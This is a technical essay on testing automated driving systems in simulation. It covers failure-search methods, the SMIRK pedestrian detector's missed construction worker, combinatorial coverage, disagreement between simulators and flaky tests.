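The simplest alternative is to test a grid of fixed values, but the worst case may lie between those values. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it included.

Schütt and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead. After each run, a program updates a surrogate model, which statistically estimates how critical each untested combination is and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then picks the combination whose result could be worst, which may be close to a known bad result or in an untested region. They tested a car turning right at a junction while a lorry and another car hid a pedestrian. In about 400 runs, they found a diagonal band of dangerous combinations and saw that one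 of the three parameters made almost no difference. A grid of 400 runs would have covered only about seven values of each parameter.

Evolutionary search, such as the genetic algorithm in the emergency braking comparison, doesn't need a surrogate model, but it relies on parts of two bad scenarios combining into another bad one, which doesn't always happen.

Neither search nor learning methods are an obvious choice for the truck. In a single run, Wang and colleagues' junction car makes 23 observations with four errors each, which gives 92 parameters. A grid with only two values for each parameter would need about 5 × 10²⁷ runs. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that researchers generally use search for small sets of parameters and learning methods, such as reinforcement learning, for long sequences. Learning methods can handle this many parameters,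 but they aren't guaranteed to find the worst case.

### More than one way to fail

A search can look very successful even if it keeps finding the same failure. Delecki and colleagues compared AST and DiFS on a simulated moon lander whose sensors gave false readings. They first collected 1,000 real failures from two billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of these failures that were close to at least one failure the method had generated.

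AST made the lander miss its pad in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the failures. DiFS made it miss in 67% of runs and covered 88% of the failures. On a system with 1,200 parameters that keeps F-16 aircraft from hitting the ground, AST covered 0.2% of the failures and DiFS covered 98%. The diffusion model of Wang and colleagues did less well in one case, vehicles arriving from the west, where it covered 43% of the failures, compared with 24% for the cross-entropy method.

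Researchers can calculate coverage only if random sampling has found enough failures to compare with. It found none for the truck, so nobody knows what share of the truck's failures the two searches found.

Counting crashes can also exaggerate the variety of failures found. Li and colleagues report that the test tool DoppelTest generated 52 accidents, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle.

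Searching for different kinds of failure requires a definition of when two failures differ. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, adapt an evolutionary algorithm that sorts scenarios into "species" and preserves good examples of each, so that one type of crash can't dominate the search. They sort by the angles between the vehicles at the most dangerous moment. Two cut-ins with different starting speeds may end in the same sideways collision, so sorting by parameter values would count one failure as two. However, two crashes with the same geometry can still have different causes.

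### Whether hard tests cover easy ones

Testers who select the most critical scenarios often assume that a system that passes them will also pass easier ones. Engineers reason the same way when they load a bridge with 40 tonnes and conclude that it can carry 20. If this assumption held for automated driving, it would remove most of the combinatorial explosion. With five parameters of ten values each, passing the hardest of the 100,000 combinations would make the other 99,999 tests unnecessary.

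Li and colleagues tested this assumption on eight open driving systems. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, and the systems built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL), and four were end-to-end models (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). In most tests, the ego vehicle had to join or cross a road on which another car had priority. The other car approached at the speed limit, and a third vehicle was stationary beyond the point where their paths met. The ego vehicle could wait or go.

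Test A is harder than test B if every safe response to A would also be safe in B. Moving either vehicle further away therefore makes a test easier. Suppose the ego vehicle needs four seconds to reach the meeting point and the other car drives at 50 km/h. The ego vehicle can go first only if the other car is at least 56 m away. If it goes first safely when the other car is 60 m away, it should also be safe at 80 m.

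All four end-to-end models broke this rule in at least one type of scenario, passing a harder test but failing an easier one in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases, depending on the model and scenario. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the test method in detail. The method always leaves at least one safe response, so impossible tests can't explain these failures. By contrast, a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer found other vehicles responsible for 151.

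Failures were far more common at distances where the right choice changes from waiting to going. All eight systems misjudged whether they could get across in time at these distances, and Transfuser did so in 71.5% of test cases in one type of scenario. Li and colleagues count these as borderline errors, but many probably contradict the assumption too. A car that waits safely when the other car is 40 m away may pull out too late when it is 50 m away. The test at 40 m is harder, but passing it by waiting doesn't show that the car can judge when to go.

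Some systems also responded to changes that should not matter. LMDrive merged in front of a car 35 m away, but waited when the researchers added another car behind that car, at 45 m. Other systems passed a test but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map.

These were open research systems tested from only a few starting positions, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial products. But the truck study hints at the same pattern. When Warner and colleagues increased the cut-in distance by 5 m, which should have made the cut-in easier to handle, AST caused a collision in all 100 runs, compared with 95% at the original distance. This isn't a clean test of the assumption, because AST's policy reacts to the truck, but it gives no reason to skip the easier distance.

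If a system fails even a few easy tests after passing harder ones, testers cannot assume that it will pass the rest of the easy tests. They have to sample the easy region as well, which contains most of the parameter combinations.

### When the situation looks harmless

Like subset simulation, these searches rely on a measure that worsens gradually before a crash. The truck study had such a measure, because a slightly larger position error can bring the vehicles slightly closer together.

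Many perception failures occur without such warning. Suppose a detector recognises a car whenever the sun is more than 10° above the horizon and misses it below that. As the sun sinks from 40° to 12°, the ego vehicle brakes as usual and the smallest distance to the car stays the same. These results give no indication that 9° is a better value to test next than 50°. Bayesian optimisation may even avoid angles below 10°, because its surrogate model predicts no change there.

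Zhang and colleagues explain why such failures are hard to rank. A triggering condition such as glare leads to harm only if later functions don't correct the resulting error and the traffic situation is also critical, for example because the gap is short. A distance-based metric measures the traffic situation, not how close the glare came to blinding the detector.

Testers could search for low detector scores instead, but then they would find many errors that never matter. For example, if glare hides a car in a single camera frame, the tracking software will usually fill the gap. A useful search would have to combine both measures, and someone would have to decide how many metres of distance should count the same as a given drop in the detector's score.

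In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) use information from inside the driving network. They point out that two scenarios can have the same collision score even though the model recognised a vehicle too late in one and focused on irrelevant parts of the road in the other. Their program records which image regions influenced each decision, how uncertain the model was and how much its steering and braking fluctuated. A vision-language model uses this record to suggest a weakness, and a language model designs new scenarios to target it. In their experiments, retraining on these scenarios made several driving models more robust than retraining on scenarios from other generators. This approach could reveal a weakness before it causes a crash, but it requires access to the network's internal calculations, which an outside assessor may not have.

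## Testing a learned pedestrian detector

The truck study used random position errors in place of a detector. This shows how a planner copes with errors, but testers have to run a trained network on images to learn which people or vehicles it overlooks. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) documented such a test in unusual detail in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and published the software, the images and the safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several companies built it as a demonstrator. It assists a human driver, so it is much simpler than an ADS, but its detector is hard to test for the same reasons.

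SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision (TTC). If the TTC is below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image and draws a box around anyone it finds. This network, a version of the widely used detector YOLOv5, has about 7.5 million learned parameters. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. If they don't, SMIRK doesn't brake. The engineers added this check to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones, because a driver can't counteract it.

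They also kept the operational design domain (ODD) very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. These limits exclude low sun, rain, dusk and parked vans.

### Many ways to walk, eight people

To create the images, the engineers varied how the pedestrian moved. For a person crossing the road, they combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car, once from each side, which gave 560 scenarios. For a person walking along the road, they combined four speeds, seven positions across the road and two directions, which added 56. Each of the 616 scenarios produced a sequence of images.

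Appearance had only eight values, the human figures in the simulator's catalogue. The engineers trained the detector on three of them and used two for their own tests. An independent team verified the result on the last three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The verification set contained 208,884 images, 97% of them with a pedestrian. These are the main requirements and results:

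| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian recognised, up to 80 m away | at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, up to 50 m away | at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, up to 80 m away | at most 0.1% per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five consecutive images | at most 3% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

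The detector alone produced too many false detections. With the anomaly detector, the system met every limit in the table, and the verification team concluded that it fulfilled its requirements. However, the specification originally required that 99% of the five-image sequences contain no more than one miss. The complete system fails this test, because 2.3% of its sequences contain at least two misses.

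### The construction worker

The testers also calculated results for slices of the data, such as running pedestrians, distant pedestrians, men, women and children. In the verification set, the slices for men, women and children contained one figure each, with about 67,500 images of that person:

| Figure | Images missed by the detector alone | Images missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
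| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the images in which SMIRK missed the child were taken from more than 80 m away, where a child covers only a few pixels. The detector recognised the construction worker better than any other figure, but the anomaly detector then rejected him in more than 2,500 images. This was probably because of his work clothes, since the training figures wore casual or business clothes.

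All the additional misses occurred within 50 m of the car. If the three figures appeared equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of the images, more than the 7% allowed. The average of 3.2% is acceptable only because the other two figures bring it down. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for the child but not for the construction worker, and they didn't include him in their log of erroneous behaviour. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking.

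In the log, SMIRK missed 22% of the pedestrians who were partly out of view at the edge of the image. The tests did not include pedestrians half hidden by a hedge or a car, because the operational design domain (ODD) contains neither.

### Twenty-five tests of the whole system

To test the complete system, the engineers divided six parameters into classes: six appearances, three starting positions, three distances, five walking directions, three walking speeds and three car speeds. These classes have 2,430 combinations. A pairwise testing program reduced them to 25 tests, which, according to Borg and colleagues, cover every pair.

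Twenty-five tests can't cover every pair, though, because six appearances and five directions alone form 30 pairs, and each test contains only one of them. The published list contains 21 of the 30. Only the woman in business clothes moves straight towards the car; the child, for example, never does. The woman ran from 20 m away in her test, and the car hit her at almost its initial speed of 16 m/s. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the start, the impact speed would have been about 3 m/s. SMIRK commanded the brakes as soon as the radar reported a low TTC, so the cause probably lies outside the pedestrian detector.

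The car avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 tests. The other two still counted as passed, because the criterion was whether SMIRK began to brake. The engineers also repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10% in all numerical values, and SMIRK passed those too. This is a sensible way to test values between the chosen speeds and distances, but it doesn't work for parameters that aren't numerical, such as whether the pedestrian is a construction worker.

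### Ten parameters for a junction

Engineers at Bosch tried to describe a more varied scene. In the main example of Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, a child crosses the road illegally at a junction with traffic lights. An expert described what the camera would receive with ten parameters:

- time of day, fog, sky and rain
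- condition of the road surface, reflections on it and shadows on it
- type of person (adult or child), pose (pedestrian, jogger or cyclist) and contrast with the background (low or high)

Clothing has no parameter of its own and is represented only through contrast, so a dark coat in front of a dark hedge and a white coat in front of snow both count as "low". Occlusion has no parameter, although the engineers list it among the known hazards for computer vision.

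The ten parameters have 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet and icy roads always reflect light reduces them to 9,216. Covering arrays reduce the number much further if testers accept a low t:

| Coverage | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2-wise | 21 |
| 3-wise | 73 |
| 4-wise | 210 |
| 6-wise | 1,224 |
| 8-wise | 4,393 |
| All combinations | 9,216 |

Gladisch and colleagues compared the pairwise set with random selection. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, and 50 random tests still missed about three. With 100 tests, random selection usually covered all of them. So in this small model the covering array needs about a fifth as many tests as random selection, and the advantage should grow with the interaction strength t.

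It also makes a test set easier to extend. A larger model of roads and lanes had 15 parameters and 1.8 × 10¹² combinations, for which 420 pairwise tests were enough. When the engineers added road friction with four values, a set built from scratch still needed 420 tests. Alternatively, they could keep the old tests, which all assumed normal friction, and add 63 more.

The same method can reveal gaps in existing data. Gladisch and colleagues applied it to Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, and recorded whether each of 34 kinds of object appeared in an image. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of all pairs of these yes-or-no values. The 464 validation images covered 82.9% and contained no tunnels. These experiments measured only coverage and didn't test whether a detector makes more errors on a pairwise set than on a random one.

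### Why appearance is harder than motion

Whether two vehicles collide depends on their size, position and movement, so an engineer can leave out the other car's colour. Sensor tests can sometimes treat appearance almost as simply. In *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios in Simulation-based Safety Validation*, Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021) designed a crosswalk test for a radar-based emergency brake. They varied position, speed and rain, but represented the pedestrian's appearance by one number, the strength of the radar reflection, which they fixed at a value equivalent to about 3 m².

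Nobody knows a short list of parameters that describes the images a camera could really record. SMIRK's small camera records 752 × 480 pixels, or more than a million values if each pixel has three colours. Nearly all combinations of these values look like noise, and only a tiny fraction are images that a camera could record.

Varying clothing alone would multiply the number of scenarios. *BarbieGait* (2026) presents a synthetic dataset for recognising people by their walk, with about 100 garments per category and more than 200,000 valid outfits. Combining these outfits with SMIRK's 616 scenarios would give more than 123 million, all on the same road and in the same sunlight. Tools for producing such variety are improving. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a tool that generates new surface textures for pedestrian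 models, and reports that a careful mix of real and synthetic images made detectors more robust. But producing more varied images does not show which differences affect a detector.

The important factor may also be a combination that nobody would think to list. RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), a conference magazine, reports that an automated search called PromptAttack found a systematic error in VGG16, an older image classifier, on rear views of small orange minivans in front of a snowy forest. To find this error with a covering array, an engineer would have needed six-wise coverage of parameters for viewpoint, size, colour, vehicle type, snow and trees. With ten values per parameter, that takes at least a million tests.

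Some differences between images don't appear in a scenario description. *BodyBridge* (2026) generated nine versions of about 900 street images, keeping the people in the same places with identical boxes around them, so that only the generated pixels differed. It then trained a pedestrian detector on real images plus each version in turn. The most faithful version made almost no difference, while less faithful ones lowered the detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by 0.010 to 0.039. This experiment was on training rather than testing, but it shows that pixels can affect a detector even when every labelled position stays the same.

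*CIT4DNN*, a method from 2024, applies combinatorial testing to the internal coordinates of a generative model instead of to named parameters. The model learns from examples how images vary, and testing its coordinates could produce combinations that no expert has listed. But an internal coordinate has no agreed meaning such as "low sun", and a model trained without images of high-visibility jackets is unlikely to generate one.

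### When one image stands for a whole class

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that one test can represent every situation in its class. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) makes this assumption precise. Experts define categories for the inputs, such as time of day (day or night) and whether a vehicle is present. Two inputs belong to the same class if they have the same value in every category. The classes show "believed equivalence" if all tests within each class have given the same verdict so far.

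Experts can assume that a detector will perform alike on every image in a class only until a new test contradicts this. In one example, experts put all images of straight roads in sunny weather into one class because they expect a detector to recognise the car ahead in all of them. The detector then misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered road in sunshine. The engineers can improve the detector or split the class by adding snow and vehicle colour to the categories.

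SMIRK's slice for male pedestrians failed in the same way. The developers' tests used a man in business casual clothes, and the final verification used the construction worker. Both walked through the same 616 scenarios in the same light. The complete system missed the first man in 0.16% of his images and the construction worker in 3.8%, about 24 times as often. A tester who used the first man to represent all men would have had no reason to expect the higher miss rate.

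A class can also be too wide because its boundary depends on another parameter. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five detectors on stop signs, mainly in simulation. They judged the detectors by whether they recognised the sign before the car reached its stopping distance. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, that distance is

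48.3 / 3.6 + 48.3² / (250 × f) metres

where f is the friction coefficient. It is about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on a slippery road (f = 0.25). Detection at 40 m is therefore early enough on the dry road and too late on the slippery one, although SMIRK's tests would put 30 m and 45 m in the same "medium" class.

This criterion also addresses a weakness of testing layers separately, because it sets the detector's limit according to the road. Vassilev and colleagues found that low light, such as from fog or a low sun, impaired the detectors most, and that the detectors' performance dropped when bad weather and obstructions occurred together.

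Testers can reduce the problem by testing many images from each class. If the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in a class, a single image has only a 1% chance of revealing this. By the formula from the first section, testers need about 300 different images per class without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. For all 9,216 combinations in the Bosch model, that is about 2.8 million images. Testers also have to choose the images at random from everything the class contains, which they can't do with eight figures from a catalogue.

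Splitting a class after a failure takes fewer tests. If testers discover that one of the five road conditions in the Bosch model needs to be split in two, they need at most 22 further tests to restore pairwise coverage, one for each value of the other nine parameters. Cheng and Yan prove that such repairs stay manageable in general. However, testers still need a failure to know where to split, and drivers, rather than testers, may encounter it.

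Testers could skip more tests by predicting their results. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a tool that learns from test results on pairs of disturbances to predict how a network will respond to three or four at once. Its aggregate error was below 7% on five image and language benchmarks, so it could help testers decide where to look next. But a low aggregate error is weak evidence that the tool would catch the rare combinations that depart from the pattern, which safety tests have to find.

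### Replacing the detector with its mistakes

Because detectors need realistic images, testing them is slow and expensive. Many programmes therefore replace the detector with a perception error model. Like Bosch's camera model in PEGASUS, it alters the simulator's list of objects, and the planner receives the result. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes this as

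PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error. It considers three kinds of error: random jumps, measurement noise and a bias that stays within fixed limits. Engineers can estimate such errors by comparing a real detector's output with the truth, and then simulate thousands of drives without producing a single image.

The truck study used a simple model of this kind. Warner and colleagues capped the position error, which is reasonable, but their model drew a new error at every time step and never removed the car from the list.

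Real detectors often miss a pedestrian for a reason that persists from one image to the next. Imagine two detectors that both miss pedestrians in 10% of images. The first misses them at random, independently in each image. At ten images per second, its chance of missing a given person for a whole second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second recognises nine people out of ten in every image and never recognises the tenth, whose coat blends into the hedge behind. Its chance of missing a given person for a whole second is 10%. An error model that contains only the average miss rate is the same for both detectors, but a planner that passes its tests with the first may hit one pedestrian in ten with the second.

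Better models let the error depend on distance, occlusion, the type of object and the previous error. Each added factor divides the data further. Ten distances, four degrees of occlusion, five lighting conditions and 200 outfits form 40,000 cells, and many would contain no recorded pedestrian. As with Bosch's camera model, the coat and the hedge affect the result only if engineers have included them. An error model also describes only one version of the detector, so retraining can make it out of date.

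Perception error models are still useful for testing planners, for example to check that a car doesn't brake hard when a distant object vanishes for a tenth of a second, but they can't provide evidence about detector failures that nobody has recorded.

### The case for naming parameters

Supporters of named parameters can accept most of this criticism. An incomplete list is still useful because it lets other people see what the testers left out. In SMIRK, the misjudged construction worker is visible only because the engineers named their slices, published the counts and recorded which figures were in each dataset. An auditor could not have found the problem from a single score for 200,000 images without those details.

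In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of learned components to show that their tests completely cover the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The procedure divides each parameter into intervals, removes combinations that are physically impossible or harmless, and lists every remaining combination that has no test. It removed about 60% of the combinations, and engineers can work through the listed ones one by one.

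Stefani and colleagues explain that a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part, disturbs the system's internal state and produces a visible error. Coverage ensures only that the test reaches the chosen interval, so they don't claim that a covered interval is safe.

Engineers can also make the labels more informative. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* distinguishes between subgroups that are missing from the data and subgroups that are present but show too little visual variety. SMIRK's male pedestrians had too little variety, with many thousands of images of very few men. Listing the number of different people next to the number of images would have made this obvious.

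Labeling existing images by hand takes a lot of work. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* proposes using large pretrained models to add the labels, then searching for combinations of labels on which the detector makes many errors. The method works on ordinary driving datasets and corrects for some of the mistakes in the automatic labels. It can reveal that a detector does badly with one combination of clothing and light, but only if someone included both among the dimensions to search.

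An auditor can therefore use named parameters to reject an inadequate test programme, such as one that includes no tests in low sun. Full coverage of those parameters is not enough to accept a programme, because the detector may still fail on something they don't describe.

### Systems without a separate detector

In SMIRK, testers could inspect the radar signal, the pedestrian detector's bounding box and the anomaly detector's output, so they could tell that the pedestrian detector recognised the construction worker and the anomaly detector then rejected the detection. If an end-to-end driving model fails to brake for the same man, testers know only that it didn't brake. Some end-to-end models also output the objects they recognise, but their braking doesn't necessarily depend on that output.

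Several shortcuts from earlier sections then no longer work. Testers can't feed the model a list of true positions, insert a perception error model or set a separate limit for detection delay. They have to produce realistic images for every run, even runs meant to test only the choice of a gap in traffic. They also can't use a lower t for a simple layer, so the sun, the coat, the gap and the slippery road all belong to one parameter space.

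Testing the whole model does avoid one source of misleading results, because only errors that change what the car does are counted. In SMIRK's statistics, a detection is false if the predicted and true boxes share less than half of the area they cover together. Some detections of distant children were classed as false under this rule, even though braking for the children would have been right.

Testers can also check such models without knowing the correct response to each image. *DeepTest* (2017), an early tool for this, added blur, rain or fog to images and checked whether the network's driving decisions remained consistent. It reports thousands of errors in three driving networks. *Drive-P2D* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical scenes to test models that combine images and language and go from perception to a driving decision. Its list of possible errors includes missing brake lights,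 detecting objects that aren't there and relying too much on text.

Such comparisons find only inconsistent results, so they miss an error that occurs in both images. A model that fails to detect the construction worker in both sunshine and fog passes the test. To find that error, testers still need an image of the worker and a rule that the car must stop.

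## Whether a simulated failure is a real one

The construction worker in SMIRK's errors was computer-generated, and most of the other failures described so far also happened in simulation. These failures matter for road safety only if a real car would fail in the same situations.

Testers can get a first indication of whether a simulated failure is real by repeating the test in a different simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They built nearly the same scene in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with one pedestrian crossing from the right on a straight road without buildings.

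A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to minimize distances and time to collision (TTC). The researchers ran it 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and kept ten scenarios from every run. All 800 scenarios led to a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

PreScan produced 229 unsafe scenarios and Pro-SiVIC 236, so the simulators seemed to agree. But many results changed when the researchers ran each scenario in the other simulator:

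| Simulator that found the scenarios | Unsafe scenarios | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Pedestrian now detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only a third of the failures in PreScan occurred again in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those in Pro-SiVIC occurred again in PreScan. In another 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC.

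Some of these differences come from how the simulators move cars and people, since in 106 scenarios the pedestrian and the car no longer came close to each other. Others probably come from the sensor models. The lowest TTC, which PeVi gets from its sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the scenarios transferred to PreScan. The pedestrians also looked different, with a man swinging his arms as he ran in PreScan and a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC.

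The failures also seemed to have different causes in the two simulators. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more. A developer using only PreScan might therefore have tried to fix a different weakness than one using only Pro-SiVIC.

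Borg and colleagues recommend relying mainly on results that hold in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping, because two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. However, the predicted failures occurred on a digital twin, which is itself a simulation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also uses agreement between simulators to guide the search for new tests.

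Relying on agreement between simulators can rule out real failures, because a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on vehicle physics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so a failure that begins in the camera might appear only in Pro-SiVIC. Simulators can also agree and both be wrong. If neither models glare, for example, both will miss the failures that glare causes at sunset.

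### From the simulator to the track

Testers have to drive a real car to find out which simulated failures are real. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in California. In their scenario, a car running the Apollo driving software turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted.

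Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre. The researchers chose two unsafe and five safe tests and repeated them on the real site with a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight runs (62.5%) of the unsafe tests were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the 15 runs of the safe tests, 14 (93.3%) were safe.

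A simulator can be right about more than nine in ten safe results and still miss most of the real failures, because safe results are far more common than unsafe ones. If these percentages applied to all 1,294 tests, the 26 or so that were unsafe in simulation would include about 16 real failures, and the tests the car passed in simulation would include about 85. This overstates the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe tests close to known failures, and the one unsafe run came from those three.

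Even when two runs get the same verdict, the causes may differ. Two track runs of the same test were both unsafe. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second and hit the dummy. In the other, its decision about whether to wait kept changing. A developer who studied only one run would have missed the other fault.

Part of the gap arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand on the track. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the movements in four track runs and simulated them again. At the worst moment, the simulated and real drives were still about 5 to 11 metres or seconds apart. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope.

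### Different results from the same test

Fremont and colleagues repeated each of these simulations five times, and the drives differed slightly even though the test had not changed. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under identical conditions.

Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle crossed safely in one run, hit a red car in another, and got stuck in a third. In a fourth run, it got stuck, then tried to drive on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The driving network was fixed, so the researchers attributed the differences to the simulator. In a separate set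 of tests in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the results did not vary.

Such differences can start with a tiny change, such as parallel calculations finishing in a different order or a rounding error shifting a vehicle slightly. The ADS then receives a slightly different image and brakes a moment later than it otherwise would, which changes the next image. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA's results varied more after collisions and when the computer was heavily loaded.

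The problem affects more than one combination of simulator and driving system. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried five combinations. Between 1% and 74% of tests changed between pass and fail, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. Tests of lane keeping alone were the most stable.

Testers can repeat every run, but this uses computing time they could spend on other combinations. If a failure appears in 20% of identical runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 additional failures by repeating tests and keeping the worst result. However, the worst result can be a glitch. In one of their runs, the car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building.

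Flaky tests also make software versions harder to compare. If a developer reruns 9,600 cut-ins after a repair and 50 results change, some or all of those changes may be unrelated to the repair.

### Motion, behaviour, sensors and networks

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another. For the cut-in, it has to reproduce how the ego vehicle moves, how the other driver behaves, what the sensors receive, and how a trained detector responds.

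Vehicle motion is the easiest part of a simulation to check, because engineers can give a real and a simulated car the same commands. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did this with a small model car on an indoor track. At the same throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns.

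The behaviour of other road users is harder to check because people react to one another. The Michigan group compared its simulated drivers' crash rate with accident statistics, but a model can have the right crash rate with the wrong mix of crashes, such as too many from cut-ins and too few rear-end collisions.

Elster and colleagues used the physical limits of radar sensors to leave out tests in which the radar could receive nothing. They calculated the maximum distance at which a radar can detect a pedestrian from the radar's transmitting power, the rain and the strength of the pedestrian's reflection. In clear air, this distance is proportional to the fourth root of the reflection's strength, so a pedestrian who reflects a tenth as much is detectable at 56% of the distance. Leaving out these tests saves effort, but if the calculated distances are too short, the test programme will miss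 real hazards. They also noted that sensor specifications usually apply only to ideal conditions.

No comparable equation predicts how a trained network will respond to a synthetic image, so engineers have to run the network on real and synthetic versions of the same scene and compare the outputs.

Lambertenghi and colleagues separated the effects of motion and perception by replacing the simulation with real components step by step. They tested an end-to-end system that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar. These were the numbers of failed runs:

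| Test | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated obstacles added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera system had failures on the difficult course that did not occur in reality, while its real failures in the unfamiliar room did not appear. Using a real car didn't help the camera system as long as its images were simulated. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run both in reality and in simulation, so its failures came from perception. The numbers are small and the car is a toy, but the results fit the concern about learned components. A simulator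 whose images differ from reality can produce false failures or miss real ones, even if the vehicle physics is right.

### Agreement where nothing happens

Developers usually check a simulator against recorded drives, which are mostly uneventful. In an earlier example, the dangerous combination of a short gap, a slippery road and a low sun occurred in one in 10,000 cut-ins. A simulator that doesn't model glare could miss every real crash in those cut-ins and still give the right result in all the others. Engineers who compared it with a random sample of real cut-ins would then find 99.99% agreement.

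Checking the dangerous version directly would take about 300 real runs with matching results in a row to show an error rate below 1%, as with the pedestrian images. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day for 25 track runs. At that pace, 300 runs of a single combination would take six full days, but the sun is low for only a small part of each day.

Search algorithms make the problem worse because they move towards any parameters that produce collisions, whether the cause is a weakness in the ADS or an error in the simulator. A simulator that is wrong in 1% of ordinary runs may therefore be wrong in a much larger share of the failures that a search finds. Errors that hide failures instead steer the search away from the parameters where they occur.

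### Simulators learned from recorded drives

Engineers can reconstruct scenes from recordings instead of building them by hand. Software turns the camera images from a real drive into a three-dimensional scene, and a virtual car drives through it. Engineers can compare the result with the original video, at least close to the recorded path.

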